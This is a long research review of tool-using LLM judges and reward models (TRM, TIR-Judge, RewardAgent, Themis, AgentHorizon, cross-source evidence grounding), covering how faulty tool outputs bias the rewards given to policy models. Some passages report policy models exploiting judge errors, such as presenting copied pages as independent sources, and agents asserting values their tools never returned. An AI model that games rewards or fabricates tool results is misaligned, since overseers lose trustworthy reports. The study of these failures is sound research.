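Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, train a reward model, TRM, to score each call made by a question-answering model. A call counts as good only if it is both necessary and well made:

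$$s_i = s_i^{\text{necessity}} \times s_i^{\text{quality}}$$

The two factors, quality and necessity, are each 0 or 1. If a judge counts the Os in the user's request instead of the letters, the call scores 0 for quality. If it counts the letters correctly and then counts them again, the second call scores 0 for necessity.

DeepSeek-R1 supplied the labels after reading complete trajectories, and 10,000 labeled trajectories were enough to train a 3-billion-parameter TRM. During reinforcement learning, a useful call earns credit even if the final answer is wrong. The call scores have a weight of only 0.01 in GRPO, so the final answer still counts far more.

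When the researchers normalized the scores of all calls in a group together, the model learned to make fewer calls to avoid the penalty for below-average ones. They solved this by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. In one test, this raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. The score had to reward both quality and necessity, because rewarding quality alone led to too many calls, while rewarding necessity alone led to fewer but worse ones.

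Adding TRM to GRPO raised average accuracy on search questions from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the gains were 2.2 and 1.5 points. About two thirds of the 2.2-point gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

TRM's scores could be especially useful for training a pairwise judge, which can reach the right verdict by luck even after a useless call. However, DeepSeek-R1 decides whether a call was necessary by reading the trajectory, not by testing what the model would have done without the call. TRM also rates only the calls that the model makes, so a skipped call gets no score.

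### The case for rewarding only the verdict

Cui and colleagues argue against any reward that depends on tool calls. They think these rewards distort the goal of training and can lead a model to call tools almost always or almost never. They train a model to answer questions about images, reward it only for correct answers, and concentrate on choosing the right training questions.

To sort the questions, they stop the model partway through its reasoning and let it continue four times with a tool output and four times without one. This gives five groups:

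- **Repairable:** The tool output raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.
- **Harmful:** It lowers the success rate by at least 50 points.
- **Saturated:** The model nearly always succeeds either way.
- **Hard:** The model nearly always fails either way.
- **Reasoning-dominated:** Results vary, but the tool output makes little difference.

The model first learns from demonstrations, including its own trajectories in which a tool output corrected the answer. Reinforcement learning then starts with a mix of 50% repairable, 25% harmful, 15% hard and 10% reasoning-dominated questions, and excludes saturated questions. The system adjusts this mix as the model's abilities change.

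This choice of data suits learning from verdicts, because a model trained this way learns most about tool calls from questions where the tool makes a large difference. On questions that depend mainly on reasoning, a call may get credit only because it appeared alongside good reasoning.

The method outperformed ordinary GRPO on the same data by about 1 to 7 points on 12 benchmarks. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, having tools lowered the score by a net 2.8 points after the demonstrations but raised it by 4.4 after reinforcement learning. The mix of questions also mattered, since tools caused a net loss of 3.5 points without the harmful questions and 4.3 points with too many repairable ones.

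These results show that selecting data carefully can improve training without a reward for calls. The main comparison changes the data but not the reward, so it doesn't test whether adding such a reward would help further. The method still needs to measure whether calls help, but it uses that measurement to select questions, whereas CIPO puts it into the reward.

Four continuations of each kind would be too few to sort the questions for a pairwise judge. If the judge guesses at random and the tool makes no difference, about 29% of questions would land in the repairable or harmful group by chance, compared with the 2.3% false rate that Cui and colleagues measured on their own questions. Using 16 continuations of each kind would lower the 29% to below 1%.

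Evidence from trained judges only partly supports the argument. AgentV-RL, which was first trained on demonstrations, needed no bonus for tool calls, but OpenReward, which had no such training, did need one. Rewarding only the verdict therefore seems most promising for judges that can already use their tools reasonably well. But it doesn't discourage needless calls, so a small penalty per call is still worth trying if those calls use substantial resources.

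## Trained judges compared with prompted ones

A developer can build a judge that uses tools by training one or by giving a general model the tools and a prompt. Prompting needs no labeled data. Xu and colleagues report that giving Qwen3 models a Python interpreter without further training raised accuracy by less than 1% or lowered it, and they conclude that judges need reinforcement learning to use code well. Their results largely support this for small models, but tests of larger models give mixed results.

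### One small model before and after training

The table shows Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy without tools, with Python but no further training, and with Python after training as TIR-Judge-Zero.

| Test | No tools | Python, untrained | Python, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, pairwise | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench, pairwise | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench, pairwise | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
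| RewardBench, pairwise | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench, pairwise | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench, pairwise | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| PPE Correctness, pointwise | 61.1 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| IFEval part of PPE, pointwise | 57.4 | 34.0 | 77.8 |

As a pairwise judge, the untrained model was barely more accurate with Python on PPE and less accurate on the other five benchmarks. Within PPE, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points in mathematics and 2.4 on IFEval, but fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points in each of the other three parts.

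The fall from 57.4% to 34.0% on IFEval is surprising, because a short program should help most with checking word counts and capital letters. Xu and colleagues don't explain it. They give half credit when a pointwise judge scores both answers equally, so a judge that learned nothing from its programs should still get about 50%. Many judgments may have ended without a usable score, but syntax and format errors affected only about 6% of cases, too few to explain the drop.

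The judging format probably matters too, since the same model with Python scored 60.8% on IFEval as a pairwise judge. A pairwise judge can check both answers with one program, so a faulty check often affects them equally. A pointwise judge writes a separate program for each answer, and a mistake in one program can reverse the ranking.

The smaller Qwen3-4B shows a similar pattern on PPE, with pairwise scores of 60.4%, 60.8% and 76.3%. But as a pointwise judge it gained 5.2 points on RM-Bench and 5.8 on JudgeBench from Python alone, which contradicts the claim that untrained models gain less than 1%. Nearly all of the RM-Bench gain came from the benchmark's code section, where the model had scored only 38.4% without tools. Since guessing would give 50%, Python may mainly have helped the model reach a usable score.

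### Separating tool use from better judging

Training also makes a judge better at reading and comparing answers, so the ten-point gain on PPE doesn't all come from better use of Python. Measuring how much training adds to the value of the tool takes four accuracies:

$$D = (A_{\text{trained, tool}} - A_{\text{trained, text}}) - (A_{\text{untrained, tool}} - A_{\text{untrained, text}})$$

The second bracket is 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge on PPE. Based on the text-only judge that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data, the first bracket is positive on reasoning and instruction following, so $D$ is probably positive there too. They gave no exact figures for that judge, so the size of $D$ is unknown.

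Results from other trained judges suggest that both effects are real. Most of AgentV-RL's improvement on MATH500 remained without Python, but ARM-Thinker's tools lowered accuracy on V\* before training and raised it afterwards. This reversal supports Xu and colleagues' claim that a judge has to be trained to use its tools.

### A stronger model with Python

Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is presumably much larger than Qwen3-8B, did benefit from Python without training as a judge. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

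| Benchmark | Gemini, no tools | Gemini with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 74.8 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 66.5 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 93.4 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 81.9 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 75.4 | 74.6 | 72.0 |

On PPE, the prompted Gemini gained 3.2 points from Python and beat the trained 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge. More than half of that gain came from IFEval, where Gemini's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.0%. Its lead over TIR-Judge, however, came from its existing skill at judging programs rather than better use of the interpreter. Gemini scored 85.2% on the programming questions with Python and 86.5% without it. If those questions were left out, TIR-Judge would average 77.5% and Gemini 76.2%.

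On the other five benchmarks, Python lowered Gemini's accuracy. The loss on RM-Bench may be larger than the table shows, because the scores for its four parts average 78.6%, not the 80.9% listed. The code part fell from 80.0% to 69.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute such declines to a limit on tool calls, which Gemini sometimes reached without finishing its judgment.

This is a fault in Gemini's tool policy, and training is one way to correct it. A developer could also raise the limit or withhold Python from tasks where it rarely helps. TIR-Judge's training includes prompts that don't mention Python, so comparing it with a Gemini that always has the interpreter slightly favors TIR-Judge. If the developer gave Gemini access to Python only for tasks like those in PPE, Gemini would keep both its 78.0% on PPE and its 93.4% on RewardBench.

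### Careful instructions as a substitute for training

Findeis and colleagues tested how far prompting can go if developers build a detailed procedure around the model. Their system, described earlier, picks the tools for each answer and can search the web, run code and check mathematics. Besides the long factual answers, they tested it on three sets of difficult pairs:

- For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. Ordinary judges were right on only 26% to 42% of the pairs. With tools, the figure rose to 72% for a GPT-4o judge that had scored 38%.
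- For grade-school mathematics, they took 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed and paired its wrong answers with correct ones. Judges with tools reached only about 56%, and GPT-4o with an elaborate prompt but no tools did better than all of them.
- On RewardMATH, which has 483 mathematics problems, tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.4% to 92.8% with a simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the elaborate one.

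On programming, the judges with tools scored about 34 points higher than the ordinary judges, but only about 22 points above chance, because the ordinary judges scored below chance. All the wrong solutions came from GPT-4, so the ordinary judges may have scored this low because they preferred its style.

Tools also lowered accuracy by up to nine points on simple programming tasks, where most ordinary judges already scored above 97%. On chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, the loss was at most about two points, mainly because the system handed 73.9% of these cases back to an ordinary judge. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 failures from this set in which the system had used a tool. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one when it should have picked the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the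 ordinary judge was also wrong, so better tool selection alone would not have been enough.

To find out how much the procedure mattered, the researchers also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search with only an ordinary judging prompt. Accuracy did not clearly improve on any of the four datasets, and with the elaborate prompt GPT-4o often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. As with Qwen3, access to a tool was not enough, but GPT-4o improved without any training once it had a procedure to follow.

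Xu and colleagues' tests of RewardAgent allow the same comparison with a small model. RewardAgent sends each instruction to fixed checking modules, and they ran it on Qwen3-8B together with the conventional reward model ArmoRM.

| Test, pairwise | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B with Python | RewardAgent on Qwen3-8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
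| PPE: IFEval | 58.4% | 60.8% | 73.0% | 80.8% |
| PPE: MATH | 80.2% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 94.0% |
| PPE: MMLU-Pro | 73.8% | 72.0% | 64.6% | 76.6% |
| PPE average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 75.7% |

On instruction following, RewardAgent used Python much better than the untrained model did by itself, and it came close to the trained judge on IFBench. Peng and colleagues measured a higher IFBench score, 75.5%, when RewardAgent used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. But RewardAgent has no module for mathematics and did worse than plain Qwen3-8B in mathematics and on knowledge questions. A fixed procedure can replace training for tasks its developer planned for, while the trained TIR-Judge improved on all five parts of PPE.

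### Five judges on three preference benchmarks

You et al. compared five judges that carry out explicit checks with three text-only judges trained to reason. They used published scores where available and ran the remaining tests themselves. One of the five, Multi-Agent Verification, uses several model calls that each check one aspect of an answer.

| Judge | Outside tools | Trained to judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
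|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | Yes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| RewardAgent | Yes | Only its conventional reward model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | No | No | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | No | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Yes | Yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM 7B | No | Yes | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 7B | No | Yes | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
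| Think-RM 7B | No | Yes | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

You et al. conclude that judges with explicit checks have no uniform advantage over text-only judges. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge was the only one of these to beat the text-only judges, and on JudgeBench two of the text-only judges scored slightly higher than it did.

TIR-Judge's JudgeBench score of 66.7% appears to be a mistake. Its other two scores in this table are for the 8-billion-parameter Zero version as a pairwise judge, but the 66.7% and its four component scores match Xu and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter Distill version as a pointwise judge. The corresponding score for the 8-billion-parameter judge is 72.0%, which would put TIR-Judge first on all three benchmarks.

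With that correction, the comparison favors training more clearly, since none of the prompted systems comes close to TIR-Judge on RM-Bench or JudgeBench. VerifiAgent, which You and colleagues ran on Qwen3-8B, scored even lower than the plain model. Xu and colleagues measured the plain model at 79.2%, 69.3% and 64.9% as a pointwise judge. The test may not suit VerifiAgent, which marks each solution only as correct or incorrect and so can't rank two answers that get the same mark.

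Themis shows that training with tools doesn't guarantee a good judge. It performed at about chance here, and Findeis and colleagues also measured only 48.0% to 49.5% when they ran it on their own datasets. They caution that their setup may have contained errors, and that Themis's code tool expects unit tests, which ordinary preference pairs don't include.

### Tests that require outside evidence

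Preference benchmarks can show only a small part of a tool's usefulness. Gemini-2.5-Flash already scores 93.4% on RewardBench, so a perfect tool policy could add at most 6.6 points, while mistakes in calling tools could lower the score by far more. In many pairs, the two answers also contain everything the judge needs, so a search engine or file browser is less useful. Python can still help with these pairs by computing something from the text, which is why the gains on PPE are concentrated in instruction following and mathematics.

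*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which judges have to look beyond the record they receive. It has 155 tasks and 516 attempts by AI agents. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files or databases, and working in office programs. Search attempts are labeled item by item, and the rest are labeled as successes or failures. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the computer so the judge can inspect it. For instance, if an agent reports that it updated a database, the judge can query the database to check.

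Judges with tools did better here without any training for the task. Their average F1, which balances wrongly accepted failures against wrongly rejected successes, was 0.72, 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read the record. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary judging tasks, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that call for outside evidence. They also tested only two models with tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The result still shows that tools can look almost useless on a benchmark of fixed answer pairs when they mainly help with other tasks.

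### Prompted judges built on 2026 models

Newer models don't all benefit from tools either. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using a computer, with a median length of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions. Swapping the recordings in each pair produced convincing failures, such as a logo with a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle.

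Some judges received the whole recording in a single request. Others worked as coding agents and used tools to choose which screenshots and actions to inspect. The table gives results on the 528 harder items for the eight models tested both ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

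| Model | Balanced accuracy, no tools | Balanced accuracy, tools | Successes accepted, no tools → tools | Failures rejected, no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 44.5% → 70.5% | 48.5% → 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% |
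| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 64.8% → 58.6% | 42.5% → 45.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 95.2% → 77.1% | 43.9% → 52.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% |

With tools, only GPT-5.5 became clearly better at recognizing both successes and failures. Five of the other models became stricter, catching more failures but also rejecting more correct work. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 18.5 points on successes and gained only 3.9 on failures. On the 683 easier items, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%, while six of the other seven models lost up to 2.8 points.

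These results make it doubtful that training matters only for small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models tested, gained almost nothing from tools. It performed about as well as Qwen 3.6 27B when neither had tools, so skill at judging did not determine which model could use them. Experience with the software may have mattered more. The OpenAI and Google models ran in their own companies' coding tools, Codex and Gemini CLI, while the open models ran in OpenCode, a separate program. GPT-5.5 probably had extensive general training in calling tools, even if none of it concerned judging. The two conditions also differ in more than the tools, because some models received their screenshots in merged groups of four when tested without tools.

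None of these comparisons shows whether further training in judging would help a model like GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues trained only the two small Qwen3 models, and the judges in AJ-Bench and AgentHorizon were all general-purpose models. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for developing judges trained specifically for computer-use tasks. The score of a judge developed on those items could be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 80.9%.

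## What happens when a tool output is wrong

A judge that has learned to rely on its tools will also rely on them when their output is wrong. The wrong output can change the verdict, which is then used to train the policy model.

### From a bad query to a bad reward

RewardAgent's factuality module can fail at any of its four steps. In the earlier example, two biographies of a chemist give different years for the same prize.

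1. When it lists the differences, the module may overlook the year and pick something trivial instead.
2. Its search query may lead to another chemist with the same surname.
3. The page it finds may not mention the prize, or may give the wrong year.
4. When it scores the answers, it may mistake the year of the nomination for the year of the award.

If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work in 81% of comparisons. The module would still, by chance, pick the right answer in about half of the rest, so its accuracy would be about 91%.

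A judge that writes programs has similar weak points, since a program can contain a bug and the judge can misread a correct result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers another error, in which agents assert values their tools did not return. You et al. point out that a verdict can look well supported despite such failures, and that a judge with a memory can carry a mistake into later steps or cases.

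A wrong verdict then trains the policy model toward wrong answers. Suppose it writes eight answers about the chemist, six with the right year and two with the wrong one. A page with the same wrong year leads the judge to reward the two wrong answers and not the six correct ones, so training makes the wrong year more likely.

### Random and systematic errors

Two invented judges both score 20% of answers wrongly. The first makes random errors, reversing the score of any answer with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the correct score is $r$, which is 0 or 1, the average score is

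$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon$$

Correct answers therefore earn 0.8 on average and false ones 0.2. Training still favors correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect judge.

Suppose two judges use search to score answers, and each is right 80% of the time. The first judge's errors fall at random across all questions. The second is always right on 80% of questions, but on the other 20% it always finds a false page and reverses every score. With enough training, a policy model could learn from the first judge to answer every question correctly, but the second would teach it to give the false answer to one question in five. A benchmark that checks each verdict once would give both judges the same accuracy.

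Search errors often repeat across samples, because the same query tends to return the same pages. Sampling more answers to the question doesn't average out these repeated errors.

Tool errors can do more damage when they favor one kind of answer, because the policy model can learn to earn reward by giving that kind of answer to many questions. TIR-Judge's faulty program, which couldn't find list items in bold, would teach a policy model to avoid bold type in lists. OpenReward searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which would favor outdated answers about anything that has changed since.

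*NEIGHBOR* (2026) measured this kind of bias in a judge that scored answers to residents' questions about community services. The judge and an expert scored the same 350 answers from seven systems, four of which had tools. The judge's average scores were within 0.42 points of the expert's for the three systems without tools, but 0.99 to 1.95 points lower than the expert's for the four with tools.

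Following its instructions, the judge treated any detail missing from the reference answer as fabricated, while the expert accepted such details if they didn't contradict the reference. Systems with tools add many such details, such as an office's opening hours, and a policy model trained on the judge's scores would learn to leave them out. This error came from the instructions rather than a tool output, but a judge could make the same mistake by treating a short search result as complete.

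Random errors are more harmful in best-of-N sampling, where the judge may score each answer only once. Suppose one of 32 answers is correct, and the judge always accepts it but also accepts each false answer 5% of the time. If the judge then picks at random among the accepted answers, it will pick the correct one only about half the time.

You and colleagues warn that training on verdicts may reinforce a judge's systematic errors, but they give no measurements of how much.

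### Themis and the altered weather report

To test whether Themis bases its verdicts on tool outputs, Li and colleagues changed the outputs for items it had already judged correctly. In their example, a user asks about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, and the right answer and the weather service both give "Sunny". The researchers changed the tool output to "Raining", so the formerly right answer now counted as wrong. They report only a marginal decrease in accuracy, without giving a figure.

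Li and colleagues conclude that Themis's verdicts closely follow its tool outputs. The result supports this and makes it unlikely that Themis simply relied on memorized weather data. It also shows that Themis's verdicts follow a tool output even when the output is false.

Accepting this output was reasonable, because rain in June is plausible and Themis had no other source. A harder test would use a calculator that returns 9 for 17 × 24, or a page that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and count how often the judge rejects the output. The result also looks better because the chosen items exclude cases in which Themis had already failed to use a correct output.

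Themis's training gave it little practice in rejecting outputs, since hiding 1% of them prepares a judge for missing outputs, not false ones.

Some evaluations reward a model for following its tools. *ToolFailBench* gives a model the lowest faithfulness score if it ignores or contradicts the tool output on a task that requires a tool. This makes sense for a live price, which the model can't know otherwise. The same rule would penalize a judge for correctly rejecting a false page.

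Current judges also seem to have difficulty detecting bad evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduces controlled faults into the work of research agents and tests whether judges notice them. The best scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. Several leading models were better at finding structural errors in tool use than claims the evidence didn't support. The faults were in another model's work, so the test doesn't show how a judge reacts when its own tool returns something false.

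### Live search compared with the model's own knowledge

RewardAgent's factuality module normally takes its evidence from the language model's own knowledge, but Peng and colleagues also tested it with live Google search. The table shows accuracy in percent, with IFBench results split by how many requirements the worse answer breaks.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, own knowledge | GPT-4o mini, live search | Llama3-8B, own knowledge | Llama3-8B, live search |
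|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 68.2 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 55.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 86.0 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 60.2 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 49.9 |
| IFBench, three or more broken | 78.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| IFBench, two broken | 69.2 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| IFBench, one broken | 78.0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

On JudgeBench, search made the stronger judge worse and the weaker one slightly better. A simple model can explain both results. Suppose a judge is right with probability $p$ on its own, and the search results favor the right answer with probability $e$. If the judge finds usable results in a share $s$ of cases and always follows them, search changes its accuracy by

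$$s\,(e-p)$$

Search therefore helps only when the evidence is right more often than the judge is without it. Any $e$ between 0.529 and 0.682 would lower GPT-4o mini's JudgeBench score and raise Llama3-8B's. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results may have contained noise or irrelevant information. The same problem may also have contributed to Themis's weak results with Google search.

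The model fits RM-Bench less well. If both judges had the same $s$ and $e$, search would hurt the more accurate one more, but Llama3-8B, the less accurate judge, lost more on both parts. A weaker judge may write worse queries and misread more pages, so $e$ depends on the judge as well as the search engine.

The JudgeBench result is also harder to interpret because Llama3-8B's router seems to have skipped the factuality module on most questions. When the module always ran, Llama3-8B was right 73.1% of the time using its own knowledge. Search results were right only 55% to 61% of the time, so they would probably lower its accuracy too.

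Some of the differences may be chance. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, and Peng and colleagues used only the knowledge part. Even with all 620, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points, so Llama3-8B's gain of 2.3 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini's fall of 7.5 points is harder to attribute to chance. However, its scores on two parts of IFBench also moved by more than 10 points, in opposite directions, even though live search should matter little for checking requirements such as length and format.

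### Weighing evidence against prior belief

A judge could avoid some of these losses by following the evidence only when it is unsure. Suppose a judge is 95% accurate on the 40% of questions it knows well and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 68%. Suppose also that search results favor the right answer 61% of the time on both kinds of question. The judge's accuracy falls to 61% if it always follows them, but rises to about 75% if it follows them only where it would otherwise guess.

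Bayes' rule gives a more general way to combine the two. If the judge starts out believing a claim with probability $p$, and a page that is right with probability $e$ contradicts it, the odds that the claim is true become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.80$, the odds fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so the judge should still be 83% confident in the claim.

The calculation works only if the judge's estimates of both probabilities are realistic. As described earlier, models often can't report when they need help, but a classifier trained on their internal activations might estimate $p$ better. A page's reliability is also hard to estimate, particularly when several pages repeat the same claim.

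### Counting independent sources

If three pages contradict the claim instead of one, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the judge's confidence should fall from 95% to 23%. If all three copied the same press release, they count as one source, and the judge should still be 83% confident. A judge that counts copies as independent sources would reverse its verdict without good reason.

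Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, train a reward model to detect this mistake in the answers of search agents. It makes no tool calls of its own. It reads the question, the documents the agent retrieved and the answer with its citations, then applies up to six checks in order:

1. A central claim cites a relevant document.
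2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Their support comes from at least two independent origins.
4. The answer doesn't miss a conflict between documents.
5. If the documents agree, the answer doesn't overstate or understate what they support. If they conflict, it attributes the disagreement to the sources involved.
6. In a conflict, the answer takes account of each source's authority, date and internal consistency.

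The number of the first failed check becomes the score, and an answer that passes every applicable check scores 7.

Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness test. In 33.2% of them, the agent supported a claim by citing several pages that did not draw on independent sources. In another 12.5%, it missed a conflict. Only 33.2% passed every check. A reward based only on correctness would give all 256 answers the same score.

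The trained reward model has 4 billion parameters and gave the exact score on 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, compared with 38.3% before training. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% using 80 times as many parameters and 6.4 times as many tokens. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52.9% at medium effort to 41.6% at high effort.

These checks could help a judge assess its own search results, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that. The checks measure how an answer handles its documents, not whether the answer is true. If two independent pages make the same false claim and no other document disputes it, an answer that repeats the claim can score 7. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the score with a test of correctness.

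*ToolFailBench* takes a similar precaution against shared errors. Its two judges use the same criteria but come from different model families and receive different additional instructions, so that they are less likely to agree just because of the prompt's wording.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Zhao and colleagues then used their reward model to train a policy model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. The retrieved documents stayed fixed and the policy model wrote only the answer, so better searching couldn't explain any improvement. They rescaled the reward model's scores linearly from a 1–7 range to a 0–1 reward and added no separate reward for correctness.

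Zhao and colleagues kept the reward model's weights frozen throughout the run, which took roughly 300,000 grading calls. They caution that the reward curve from training shows the policy model fitting this reward model and is not evidence of better answers. To measure answer quality, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the policy model's answers to 512 questions before and after training.

| Measure, scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | After |
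|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.83 | 4.19 |
| Answers that fail the citation check | 36% | 4% |
| Answers that score 5 or higher | 19% | 40% |
| Answers that pass every check | 5% | 10% |

The improvement therefore carried over to a second judge, but much of it came from better citations. Among answers that passed the citation check, the average rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. Among those that reached the conflict check, the share that missed a conflict fell from 39% to 35%. Both comparisons are rough because the groups contain different answers before and after training.

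Gemini is also not a fully independent check, because it applied the same six criteria and Zhao and colleagues had used it to screen their benchmark's test cases. If the criteria favor some kind of bad answer, both models could reward it.

The researchers describe a way to look for such exploitation. When all the support for a claim has a single origin, no honest answer can score above 3, so a higher score means that the evaluating judge has made a mistake or that the policy model has learned to present copies as independent sources. The same idea would work for a judge with tools if a developer included questions for which the correct maximum reward is known, and stopped training if the policy model's rewards started to exceed it.

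When Zhao and colleagues used a reward model with 73.5% accuracy instead of one with 83.9%, the share of answers that scored 5 or higher was about ten percentage points lower.

### Training on false and conflicting evidence

A judge could learn not to rely on every tool output if some of its training examples contained false outputs but kept the correct label. The verdict reward would then favor trajectories in which the judge detects the error. Similarly, *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trains agents in noisy environments to make them more robust.

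Training with too many false outputs would teach the judge to ignore the tool. The invented judge that counts Os is right 60% of the time by reading and 90% with a program. If each corrupted output reverses the verdict the judge would have reached with the program, then once more than 37.5% of outputs are corrupted, following the program is right less often than reading. Training on verdicts would then discourage the judge from using the program. The right share of false outputs should depend on how often the real tool fails, which a developer may not know.

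Zhao and colleagues' results support deliberately creating difficult evidence. Only two of their 256 real answers failed the sixth check, too few to learn from, so they added documents to real search results to create agreement or conflict where needed, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen check. With the same amount of training data, reward models trained on these examples were more accurate than those trained on ordinary answers, by 12.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 20.2 points at 8 billion.

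Artificial examples can also teach a reward model to recognize fake documents instead of weighing the evidence. In an early version of the data, a simple rule based on date format, text length and the absence of web-page clutter flagged 90.5% of the added documents and no real ones. The researchers then matched the style of each added document to the real ones around it, inserted it at a random position and added the same number of documents to every example. After these changes, the rule flagged none of the added documents.

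About 81% of early examples that failed the sixth check had answers with emphatic or absolute language, so a reward model could also have learned to penalize a confident tone. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the rules for constructing examples to require a neutral tone.

The training method mattered too. After training on demonstrations alone, the 8-billion-parameter version accepted nearly every answer when checking whether the answer attributed a conflict to its sources. Its F1 on that check, averaged over passes and failures, was 0.41. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.94.

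Other tests with conflicting or false documents, such as ClashEval and WikiContradict, mostly evaluate question-answering models. They measure whether a model can resist a misleading document, but not how its mistakes would affect a policy model trained on its verdicts.

### Letting the judge abstain

When the evidence is weak or contradictory, a judge could decline to give a verdict. The judge that knows 40% of questions well and guesses on the rest would be 95% accurate if it gave verdicts only on the questions it knows. A developer could send the remaining questions to a person or leave them out of training.

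If the training program gives a reward of 0 to any answer the judge can't assess, the policy model learns to avoid claims that are hard to check, even when they are true. Dropping the whole group of answers to the same question would be safer, because none of them would then get an advantage. But if the judge abstains on most questions about one subject, the policy model will learn little about that subject. You et al. recommend that evaluations report both the share of cases a judge decides and its accuracy on those cases.

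## Whether tool use transfers to new tasks and tools

A developer will often use a judge on cases unlike those in its training data. The judge's tool use transfers if it still calls tools when they help and not otherwise. Cases can be new in four ways, and transfer to each kind needs separate evidence.

| New element | Example | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A judge trained to check word counts gets a request with a different limit | The tool adds about as much accuracy as on the training prompts, with a similar number of calls |
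| Task type | A judge trained on mathematics compares two chat replies | Calls become rare where the tool is useless and stay common where it helps |
| Verdict format | A judge trained on pairs scores single answers | The judge does better in the new format with the tool than without it |
| Tools | A judge trained with Python gets a search engine | The judge writes valid requests to the new tool, on the right cases, and its verdicts improve |

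Many results in earlier sections come from tests on new prompts of a type the model saw in training. For example, Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on 2,254 examples from MATH, and one of the five parts of PPE Correctness also comes from MATH. High accuracy on that part shows that the judge can handle new problems, but not that it can handle a new type of task.

### Why a higher score is not enough

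Suppose a new benchmark has 1,000 cases. On 100 of them, a tool raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and on the other 900 it makes no difference. After training, three judges each get 40 more verdicts right. The first calls the tool on all 1,000 cases, the second calls it only on the 100 where it helps, and the third never calls it but has learned to compare answers more carefully. All three gain four points in accuracy, but only the second has a tool policy that suits the benchmark.

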